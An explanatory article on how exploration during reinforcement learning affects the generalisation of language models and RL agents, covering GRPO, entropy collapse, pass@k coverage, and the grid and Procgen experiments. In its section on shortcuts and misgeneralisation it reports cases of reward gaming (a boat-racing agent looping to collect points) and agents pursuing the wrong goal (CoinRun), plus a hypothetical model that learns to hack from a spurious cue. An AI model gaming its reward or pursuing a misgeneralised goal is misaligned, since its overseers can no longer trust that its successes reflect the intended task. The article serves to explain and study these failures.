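# Exploration failures and the robustness of language model generalisation

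## What does it mean for a language model to explore?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. In this setting, exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best to find out whether they are better than they look. Every such system has to divide its efforts between exploration and exploitation, which means repeating what has already worked. It needs to explore to avoid settling for the first tolerable solution it finds, but it benefits from what it finds only by exploiting it.

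The problem arose in language models once developers began training them by trial and error too. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous corpus. Developers then turn this text predictor into something that answers questions, in later stages called post-training. For mathematics and programming, much of post-training now consists of letting the model attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. In this kind of training, the model learns only from solutions it produces itself.

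A model that tries too few solutions may therefore settle early on whichever one happened to work, or learn to choose its method by a feature of the question that is irrelevant to which method is right. Either habit does little harm on problems like those in training, but could make the model fail on unfamiliar ones. Many researchers find this hypothesis plausible. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025), for instance, calls structured exploration central to broad generalisation and says it prevents early overcommitment, though it draws that lesson from older reinforcement learning, not from language models.

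### Three activities under one name

In research on language models the word "exploration" covers at least three activities.

In training, exploration means variety among a model's many separate attempts at the same problem. An automatic check marks the answers, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. The more the attempts differ, the better the chance that one is worth reinforcing. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) argue for this kind of "deliberate exploration", which their training method encourages by adding a bonus to the reward for answers unlike the others. They worry that ordinary reinforcement learning may only amplify what the model could already do. Anything the model gains from this exploration is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

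A model can also explore within a single chain of reasoning while it answers a question. It proposes an approach, checks it, drops it and tries another. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "in-context exploration" and distinguishes it from exploration during training. The model's parameters don't change, and it gets no information beyond the question and what it has written so far.

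A model can also explore by acting in an environment to gain information. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give a model a fixed number of queries to a black box that contains hidden solutions. In one task, the box contains a curve with many moderate peaks and a single tall, narrow one. The model queries the height of the curve at one point after another, and its score is the highest value it finds. It can't locate the tall peak by reasoning alone, because nothing in the prompt indicates where the peak is. An agent (a model that takes actions, such as calling tools) explores badly in this sense if it stops testing its options too soon.

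Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues use nearly the same phrase as Wang and colleagues in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, but they mean something different by it. Their model chooses repeatedly among options with unknown pay-offs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, with its earlier choices recorded in the prompt. Exploring in this sense means acting to gain information, which has little to do with weighing several ideas within one line of thought.

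Evidence about one of these activities is therefore not automatically evidence about another. A model might make a hundred nearly identical attempts at a problem but compare the same five methods within each attempt. Another model's attempts might vary widely even though each one commits to a single method in its first line. An agent can also reason through a dozen theories about a faulty machine without pressing the button that would distinguish between them. The three activities are probably causally linked, since training shapes how a model reasons and reasoning shapes what an agent does, but each link needs separate evidence.

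### Policy, temperature and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability distribution from which the model draws that token. Appending a token to a text has only one possible result, so all the randomness in a model's attempts comes from the policy. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first token to the marker that ends the answer.

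To get its probabilities, the model computes a raw score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores by the formula

$$\pi(v \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

where $s$ is the state and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user picks. Suppose that at some point only two tokens are in play: one opens an algebraic solution and has probability 0.98, the other opens a geometric one and has probability 0.02. Those are odds of 49 to 1 at a temperature of 1. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, which gives 7 to 1, and the geometric opening now comes up one time in eight. Halving it squares them, to 2,401 to 1. Temperature is a blunt instrument, however. It applies at every token alike, so the setting that gives geometry a chance also raises the chance of a slip in the arithmetic. Yang and colleagues describe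 the exploration it produces as broader but undirected.

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the possible tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\,\log \pi(v \mid s)$$

With natural logarithms, the 98-to-2 split above has an entropy of about 0.10, the seven-to-one split has 0.38, and an even split would have 0.69, the maximum for two tokens. Researchers usually average entropy over the tokens of many rollouts and track it during training. A rapid fall, known as entropy collapse, leaves the rollouts nearly alike. Entropy is an imperfect measure of exploration because it measures variety in tokens, and a model can write the same proof in fifty different wordings. Yang and colleagues criticise most current methods for encouraging exploration on the same grounds, since many superficially different outputs may follow one underlying strategy.

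### How rollouts turn into learning

Post-training for reasoning commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate written solutions by raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The model generates no solutions of its own at this stage, so it is trained only on the methods that the dataset's creators included. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* that such datasets contain one or a few worked solutions for most problems.

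Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often follows. The model produces its own rollouts, an automatic verifier scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For a mathematics problem, the verifier may compare the final answer with the known one, and for a program it may run a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, given only at the end of the rollout, with no scores for intermediate steps.

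GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is a common algorithm for RLVR. For each prompt it draws a group of $G$ rollouts and compares every reward with the rest of the group. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of a rollout with a positive advantage more likely and those of a rollout with a negative advantage less likely. Take a group of eight with one success. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the lone success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. The update pulls hard towards the one solution that worked and pushes lightly away from the others.

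If all eight fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. Every advantage is therefore exactly 0, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight succeed, because each reward then equals the mean of 1.

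Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the point in a single equation. For pass-or-fail rewards, they prove, the update from one prompt equals

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $k$ is the number of successes in the group, $\bar{s}_+$ is the average change to the parameters that would make the successful rollouts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same average for the failures. The bracket gives the direction of the update, away from the failures and towards the successes, and $\sigma$ scales the step. The factor $\sigma$ is largest when the group splits evenly between successes and failures, and zero when all the rollouts succeed or all fail. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, therefore discards groups where every rollout has the same outcome and keeps sampling until it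 has filled its batch with mixed groups.

A group of rollouts that all fail produces no update when each rollout is scored against its own group, but it can produce one under other scoring rules. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) analyses a rule that gives every success +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the other rollouts. Under that rule, a group of eight failures produces an update that, on average, makes a future success more likely. But such a group still contains only examples of what to avoid, not a working solution.

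### A solution that turns up one time in fifty

Suppose a model can solve a certain problem only by a method it rarely uses, and each rollout succeeds with probability $p = 0.02$. A hundred independent rollouts will very probably include at least one success, because the chance that they all fail is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%.

The standard measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. For a single problem it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so in the example pass@1 is 2% and pass@100 is about 87%. In practice nobody knows $p$. Evaluators draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible selections of $k$ samples would include a correct one:

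$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Averaged over a set of problems, pass@k at large $k$ measures coverage, the share of problems a model can solve when it gets many attempts. Coverage can differ between models with the same pass@1. A model that solves every problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%, and so does a model that always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the others. With a hundred attempts per problem, the first model's coverage is about 87% and the second's is still 2%. High coverage is of limited use to someone who wants a single answer, and even someone with a hundred answers needs a way to recognise the right one.

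GRPO conventionally draws 8 or 16 rollouts per problem at each training step, according to Bay and Yearick, who also give the probability that the rollouts in a group all succeed or all fail as $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With $p = 0.02$ and a group of eight, this is 85%. A training step therefore usually misses a solution that an evaluation with a hundred attempts would probably find, and when it misses, GRPO learns nothing from the problem. The group would need 35 rollouts for an even chance of at least one success. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of rollouts needed to get both a success and a failure as $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, which is about 50 in this case.

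Training may still find a solution that it missed the first time. If the policy uses the rare method in 2% of rollouts, and training returns to the problem ten times with eight rollouts each time, the chance of at least one success is about 80%. But this assumes that the policy stays the same, and it does change, because training on the other problems in each batch adjusts the same parameters. If those adjustments cut the method's rate to 0.2%, the chance of a success over the ten visits falls to about 15%. Training can therefore make a solution unlikely to be found without ever penalising it directly.

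### Spurious cues, shortcuts and unfamiliar tasks

The rest of the hypothesis concerns what a model learns instead of the solutions it missed. Many problems contain decision points, where several continuations are possible and the preceding text does not show which will succeed. For example, a model may have to choose between solving a mathematics problem in prose and writing a short Python program. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a model which sees only the choice that worked, without the reason for it, may learn to choose by a spurious cue, meaning a feature that accompanies the right choice in training but does not make it right. Similarly, a pupil whose worksheets use the word "altogether" only in addition problems may learn to add whenever the word appears. This works on the worksheets but fails when a question uses "altogether" for the total number of apples to be divided equally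 among four children. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a hypothetical equivalent in a trained model. If the instruction to hack appears only in cybersecurity exercises, the model may learn to hack whenever the code looks like such an exercise, whether or not the prompt tells it to.

A shortcut is a way of earning the training reward without doing the intended task. A pupil who copies answers from the back of the book has found one if the teacher checks only final answers. Yang and colleagues describe a well-known case from a boat-racing game, where an agent earned points for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, collected the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

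Training scores may not reveal either fault, because during training the cue still points to the right method and the shortcut still earns the reward. The faults appear on out-of-distribution (OOD) tasks, which differ systematically from the training tasks, for example in length, difficulty or kind. For a driver who has only driven on dry summer roads, driving on snow is an OOD task. Some of what the driver knows carries over, but some of it, such as when to brake, was right only because the road was dry.

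Each step in the argument from narrow exploration to OOD failure could fail to hold. A model may settle early on a method that happens to be sound and general, in which case exploring narrowly does little harm. A model can also learn to rely on spurious cues during SFT, where it does no exploring and the fault lies in the data. The boat in the racing game found its loop by trying things, and a wider search may find more such shortcuts as well as more legitimate solutions.

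## Why would exploration in training affect behaviour on unfamiliar tasks?

The theoretical case comes from reinforcement learning on video games and grid worlds, using agents that were not language models. Those agents often mastered their training levels and then did badly on new levels of the same game. Most attempted fixes treated this as a fault in how the neural network represents its input, and borrowed remedies from image recognition. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) proposed limited exploration as a further cause. An agent collects its own training data, so it learns little about the parts of its environment that it rarely visits, and a new level may begin in one of those parts.

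### Families of environments

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state follows each action, and a reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A contextual MDP is a family of Markov decision processes with a common structure. Each state has two parts, $s_t = (c, s'_t)$. The context $c$ stays fixed for a whole episode, which is one attempt from start to finish, while $s'_t$ changes as the agent acts. In a maze game, $c$ would be the layout of the maze and $s'_t$ the agent's position in it. The agent trains on a limited set of contexts and then faces new ones without further learning. The aim is a single policy that earns a high average reward across the family.

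A common test bed is Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates the levels. Researchers typically train an agent on 200 levels of a game and then test it on the full range of levels.

### Two learners on a small grid

Jiang and colleagues first made their argument using a 5×5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, at (0, 0). It earns a reward of 2 for reaching the corner at (4, 0), four moves away in a straight line, and loses 0.04 for every other move. The test changes only the starting position, which is now a third corner, (0, 4), eight moves from the goal.

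Both learners they compared use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The estimates are stored in a table with one entry for each square and direction. After every move, the learner shifts the entry it has just used towards the reward it received plus its highest estimate for the next square. Information about the goal therefore spreads backwards through the grid, but only along moves that the learner makes.

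The learners differ in how they choose those moves. The greedy one takes the move with the highest estimate, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it moves at random. The exploring one follows a rule known as UCB, for upper confidence bound, and takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has made that move from that square, and $c$ (here just a constant) sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is large for neglected moves and shrinks as the learner repeats them, so the learner keeps returning to neglected squares even after it has found a good route.

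Over 1,000 episodes, both learners find the best route from the training start. The greedy learner's estimates are good near that route but poor on the far side of the grid, where it seldom goes. When it starts from the new corner, it has to rely on estimates it has hardly updated, so it does poorly and its results vary widely between runs. The UCB learner has tried moves all over the grid, and it reliably finds the best route from the new corner across 100 runs. Adding randomness to the greedy learner is not enough to match UCB. Jiang and colleagues tried ten values of $\varepsilon$, and even with the best, 0.9, the greedy learner did much worse.

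A table can't apply what it learns about one square to similar-looking ones, so a better representation of the grid can't explain the difference. But exploration is not the only thing that helps. Policy gradient and Sarsa($\lambda$), two other algorithms with fairly naive exploration, also beat the greedy learner but don't beat UCB. Both update their estimates along a whole trajectory at once, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that this spreads information about the goal to rarely visited squares faster.

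### Exploring where the agent lacks data

Counting visits doesn't work in a video game, where the agent may never see exactly the same screen twice. Jiang and colleagues therefore replaced the counts with a measure of the agent's uncertainty, and they had to choose the right kind. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so exploring reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as a noisy sensor, and an agent drawn to it would learn little. Contextual MDPs contain a good deal of aleatoric uncertainty, because the same screen can be worth different amounts in different levels and the agent can't tell which level it is in.

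The resulting method, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), gives the network five output modules that learn from different samples of the agent's experience. Each module predicts a distribution of possible future rewards for every action. Where their predictions differ, the agent lacks data, and EDE adds a bonus in proportion to the difference. It also runs 64 copies of the agent in parallel with bonuses of different sizes, so that some copies keep exploring after the others have settled on a strategy.

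On Procgen, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the best earlier method of its type. Jiang and colleagues also tried it on Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. They changed only the exploration in an existing agent, Rainbow, which raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%. But Crafter has a practically endless supply of training worlds, so it measures how well an agent learns across many environments rather than how it copes with unseen ones.

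The Procgen results are also uneven. The table compares EDE with PPO, a popular algorithm without EDE's uncertainty bonus, on five of the games.

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, test levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, test levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
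| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

On BigFish, the game Jiang and colleagues used to tune EDE's settings, both agents score about five and a half points lower on test levels than on training levels, so EDE's whole advantage is already present in training. This fits a simpler explanation, which Jiang and colleagues also raise, that better exploration helps an agent master its training levels and some of that mastery carries over. The two explanations could both be true, and they can't be separated using the Procgen scores, though they can be in the grid, where both learners had mastered the training task. It is also hard to interpret EDE's poor performance on Miner as a failure to generalise, because it barely learned the training levels. Jiang and colleagues attribute its weakness on Miner, Maze and two other games to the long-range planning those games require.

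### When the best policy in training repeats its mistakes

A policy can also generalise badly because training gave it no incentive to explore at test time. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a guessing game in which the agent has to name the item of clothing in a small picture. The agent loses a point for each wrong guess and tries again with the same picture until it guesses correctly, which ends the episode.

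The best policy on the training pictures is to give the right label immediately, and DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, learns to do this. On new pictures it is sometimes wrong, and because its choice depends only on the picture, it repeats the same wrong answer at every later step. Ghosh and colleagues compared DQN with two variants, one that guesses at random after a first mistake and one that works down its list of labels by elimination. All three do equally well on the training pictures, but the two variants do better on new ones. Training could not have taught the agent to prefer either variant, because an agent that labels every training picture correctly the first time never needs a second guess.

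Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable MDP, in which part of the state is hidden from the agent. Many environments are consistent with what an agent saw in training. In the guessing game, these are the different ways of labelling the new pictures. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP takes place in one of these environments, drawn at random according to how probable each is given the training evidence, and the agent doesn't observe which one. If the agent's initial assumptions about the possible environments are right, a policy's average reward in this POMDP equals its expected reward at test. So an agent with limited training has to act as if a picture's label were partly hidden, even though the picture fully determines it.

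Suppose the training evidence leaves two possible labels for a picture, "shirt" with probability 0.8 and "coat" with probability 0.2, and an agent keeps guessing until it is right. An agent that always guesses "shirt" never gets the coats right. An agent that remembers its guesses can try "shirt" and then "coat", which takes an average of 0.2 wrong guesses. An agent with no memory can't rule out a label it has already tried, but it can randomise its guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of that label's probability, which here means guessing "shirt" two times in three. It then makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average, compared with 1.0 if it chose the labels in proportion to their probabilities.

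The right amount of randomness therefore depends on how unsure the agent is. A good maze agent would walk straight to the exit in mazes like those it trained on, and wander only in mazes it found unfamiliar. Ghosh and colleagues prove that methods that add randomness without regard to the agent's uncertainty can do arbitrarily badly. Their algorithm, LEEP, approximately matches randomness to uncertainty by training four policies on overlapping sets of levels and combining them, so that the agent may still try any action that one of the four favours. It beat PPO on three of four Procgen games and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from, but LEEP's did not.

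Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, took this further by training a separate policy to explore, with a reward for visiting states unlike those it had already seen in the episode. After training on 200 mazes, this policy explored new mazes almost as well as old ones, with a gap of 1.7%, while an agent trained to reach the goal had a gap of 38.8%. Their combined agent follows a group of goal-seeking policies when they agree and explores when they don't. It solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for the previous best method. EDE did poorly on the Maze game, so exploring at test time may help where exploring in training did not, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

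### Which correlations can exploration break?

In the grid experiment, the learner could have visited the new starting corner during training. But an unfamiliar task may consist entirely of states that no amount of exploration in training would reach. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, call such tasks unreachable and argue that exploration can still help with them by removing spurious cues from the training data.

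Their example has four training environments, each a cross with a different background colour. The agent starts at the end of one arm, a different arm in each environment, and has to move to the centre. If it only takes the direct route, each colour always goes with the same move, so a rule such as "on a red background, move left" works as well as heading for the centre. A PPO agent learned all four environments perfectly but failed when the background had a new colour. If an agent also visits the other arms, it sees every colour with every move, and colour no longer predicts the right move. An agent trained this way transferred to the new colour.

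More exploration isn't always better, even when it can expose a cue. Weltevrede and colleagues also tested agents in Four Rooms, a navigation task, on layouts that were unreachable from the training ones. Their method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration, keeps that data out of the main agent's training, and then has the agent solve the task from wherever it ended up. They compared this with a practice borrowed from EDE, running parallel copies with different exploration bonuses, which covered more of the environment but generalised less well. They suggest that an agent's value estimates are often wrong in states it visits only to explore, and that learning wrong values creates new spurious correlations. They acknowledge that their results do not fully isolate this trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

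The agent on the cross could not change the background colour, but it could reach a position where the colour was the same and a different move was right. Exploration can expose a spurious cue only if some available sequence of actions leads to a situation like this, where the cue does not predict the right choice.

CoinRun is a case where no such actions seem to exist. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced this game, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation,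 because the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a program that only ever moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%.

The design of Langosco and colleagues' levels suggests that a more exploratory agent would not do better, though they did not test this. However much the agent explored, the coin would still be next to the wall at the far end, where touching it ends the episode. Going to the coin and going as far right as possible therefore earn the same reward in every training level. The same problem arises in another of their games, in which the agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. The training levels contain twice as many chests as keys, so the agent can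 never have a key to spare, whatever order it does things in. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

Changing the training levels did help in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could then find coins anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where the reward was always in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location as a guide until the reward could appear in quite a large region. Exploration presumably matters again once the levels vary, since an agent has to reach a displaced coin at least once to learn that it gives a reward.

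The pupil whose worksheets use "altogether" only in addition problems is in the same position as the CoinRun agent. Trying division on those worksheets produces only wrong answers, which makes adding look even better. The pupil needs a worksheet with a different kind of problem.

### What pretraining changes

The grid learners started with no knowledge of where any move led, whereas a language model starts reinforcement learning with a strong prior over what to try, because pretraining has taught it which continuations of a text are plausible. This difference affects how much of the argument applies to language models.

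A language model may already know methods that it never tries in reinforcement learning, whereas the greedy learner had almost no information about the far side of the grid. For example, a model that solves every training problem by algebra may still be able to do geometry because it learned geometry in pretraining. Narrow exploration would then do harm mainly by making the model less likely to use what it has already learned.

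The prior also determines what exploration can find. The UCB learner could try every move from every square, but a language model can't explore by choosing whatever it has tried least. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has ten billion possible two-token continuations, nearly all of them nonsense. It finds working solutions only because the prior makes sensible text likely. The same prior makes some valid methods so improbable that they may never appear in a rollout.

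The grid's mechanism does not literally apply to language models either. Because the prompt is part of the state, no rollout on one problem passes through a state belonging to another, so every new problem is unreachable in Weltevrede and colleagues' sense. Any benefit from exploring the training problems has to come through the parameters that all problems share, for example by weakening the model's reliance on a spurious cue, and only experiments on language models can show whether it does. Pretraining may sometimes weaken that reliance without any exploration. A model that has read thousands of problems containing the word "altogether" has seen it used for division as well as addition, even if its later training problems use it in only one way. But the model can also learn spurious cues from the pretraining corpus and carry them into reinforcement learning.

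## Why does reinforcement learning narrow what a model tries, and are the other solutions lost?

A pretrained model can usually solve a problem in more than one way, though it uses some methods far more often than others. RLVR tends to shift the balance among successful methods further towards the one the model already used most, even though it rewards every correct answer equally.

### Why the likelier of two correct methods pulls ahead

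Suppose a model can open its answer with method A, B or C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B always lead to the right answer and C never does, so the average reward is $J = 0.8$. Training moves the raw score $z_i$ of each method in proportion to the policy gradient, which is the direction that raises the average reward fastest:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of method $i$ and $r_i$ is its reward. For A this gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.10. For B it gives +0.06, and for C −0.16.

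A and B earn the same reward, 0.2 above the average. A's score rises more only because the model samples A more often. The odds of A over B depend on the gap between their scores, so A's lead widens with every update. The table shows the example as training continues in small steps.

| Probability of C (failure) | Probability of A | Probability of B | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |
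| 10% | 59% | 31% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 78% | 21% | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 9.5 |

B's probability rises slightly at first, because training moves probability from C to both correct methods, A and B. Once C has little probability left, A's further gains come from B. B's probability then keeps shrinking towards zero, more and more slowly, even though every attempt that used B succeeded.

GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. In a large group, this scales all three updates by the same factor, so the model follows the same path in the table at a different speed. Starting with A and B equally likely wouldn't prevent the split either. Their expected updates would be equal, but a group of eight rollouts would usually contain more of one than the other by chance, and that lead would then grow in the same way.

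The example gives each method its own score. In a real model, methods share parameters and take hundreds or thousands of tokens to carry out, so the numbers illustrate a tendency but don't predict how fast any particular model will narrow the range of methods it tries.

### When rewards raise or lower entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a more general account. They derive that the change in entropy depends on a covariance between how probable a token already is and how much the update raises its score. With policy-gradient algorithms, the change in score is proportional to the token's advantage. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) contains a short proof of a closely related identity:

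$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\log \pi(y),\ \frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y)\right)$$

When training mostly boosts choices that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the example with three methods, the covariance starts at +0.032. It is negative if a model chooses a wrong method 90% of the time and the only correct one 10% of the time. Rewarding the correct method then evens out the probabilities and raises entropy. So reinforcement learning narrows a policy when the choices the model already makes most often are mostly the rewarded ones. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which would explain why entropy kept falling.

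Researchers disagree about how well the covariance predicts entropy. Cui and colleagues report a close match. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared 44 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from 11 training runs, leaving out runs that had failed. The covariance predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of the 44 pairs and accounted for about 94% of the variation in the size of the change. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), however, found only weak correlations. It suggests the theory fails because it assumes a simple optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, rather than the one used in practice. Time scale may also matter, because entropy and covariance both fluctuate a lot from one training step to the next, and some of that noise would average out between checkpoints.

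Cui and colleagues also fitted a formula that relates entropy $H$ to performance $R$ on test problems:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to the data. When entropy reaches zero, $e^H = 1$ and performance peaks at $b - a$. Near that point $e^H$ is roughly $1 + H$, so performance rises almost linearly as entropy falls. Cui and colleagues conclude that a model gains performance by using up its entropy, and that its final score can therefore be predicted early in training. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives an approximate relation of the same form, under assumptions that include a particular learning-rate schedule and a fully trained policy that always earns the reward.

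The formula describes training runs in which nobody intervened to keep entropy up, so it doesn't show that a model must lose entropy to improve. Cui and colleagues' own remedy, which limits updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, suggests that it needn't. According to the *Recipe* page for their method in verl, a training library, this beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% on a 32-billion-parameter one. The predicted ceiling therefore seems to depend on the training recipe as well as the model.

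### How early diversity falls

In measured runs, most of the fall in entropy comes near the start of training. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a blog post summarising Cui and colleagues' paper of the same title, describes experiments on eleven open models from four families, with three training algorithms. Entropy fell by 73% within the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training. By then the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

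Entropy also reflects differences in wording that don't change the meaning. In *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026) used a measure closer to meaning. They trained two small vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, with GRPO, and drew ten responses per validation problem at each training step. A separate model turned the reasoning in each response into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts had vectors close together. The average distance between these vectors dropped sharply in the first 20 steps, before the models had seen much of the training data.

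Tian and colleagues also give examples of approaches that disappeared after training. On geometry problems that a trained model repeatedly failed, it nearly always set up and solved equations, whereas its base model sometimes found a simpler way by checking candidate answers. When counting many objects, the trained model listed them one by one, while the base model could reach the answer faster by elimination. Sets of four responses from base models were also more likely to contain a correct answer when their reasoning was more varied.

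Some of the early drop in diversity may come from the model learning to answer in a consistent form. Base models often write badly formatted or incoherent answers, and correcting these would make responses more alike without removing any approach to the problem. Diversity could therefore fall a long way before the model lost the ability to solve anything. To test whether it loses that ability, researchers count the problems it can still solve when given many attempts.

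### Trained models and their base models over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew. At 128 attempts on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. On the AIME 2024 competition, two other trained models started nearly 30% ahead of their base models but ended up behind them.

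Yue and colleagues also tracked coverage during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others.

| Training step | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
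| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on the test problems more than doubled and coverage hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points while coverage fell by 4.4 points.

Coverage fell under some algorithms but not all. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six of them, and three (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) finished with test coverage between 69.2% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Their pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 26.8% and 28.1%. So single-answer accuracy can improve a lot without reducing coverage, at least early in training.

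Lucky guesses can't account for much of the difference in scores between base and trained models over many attempts. A wrong argument can end in the right number, and a model with more varied answers will guess correctly more often, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The difference in scores also appeared in programming, where a guess would almost never pass all the tests.

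### A solution can become rarer without disappearing

Pass@1 can rise while coverage falls. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 10% of attempts. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second, so its pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, the average of 90% and 0%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, but the trained model can solve only the first, so pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

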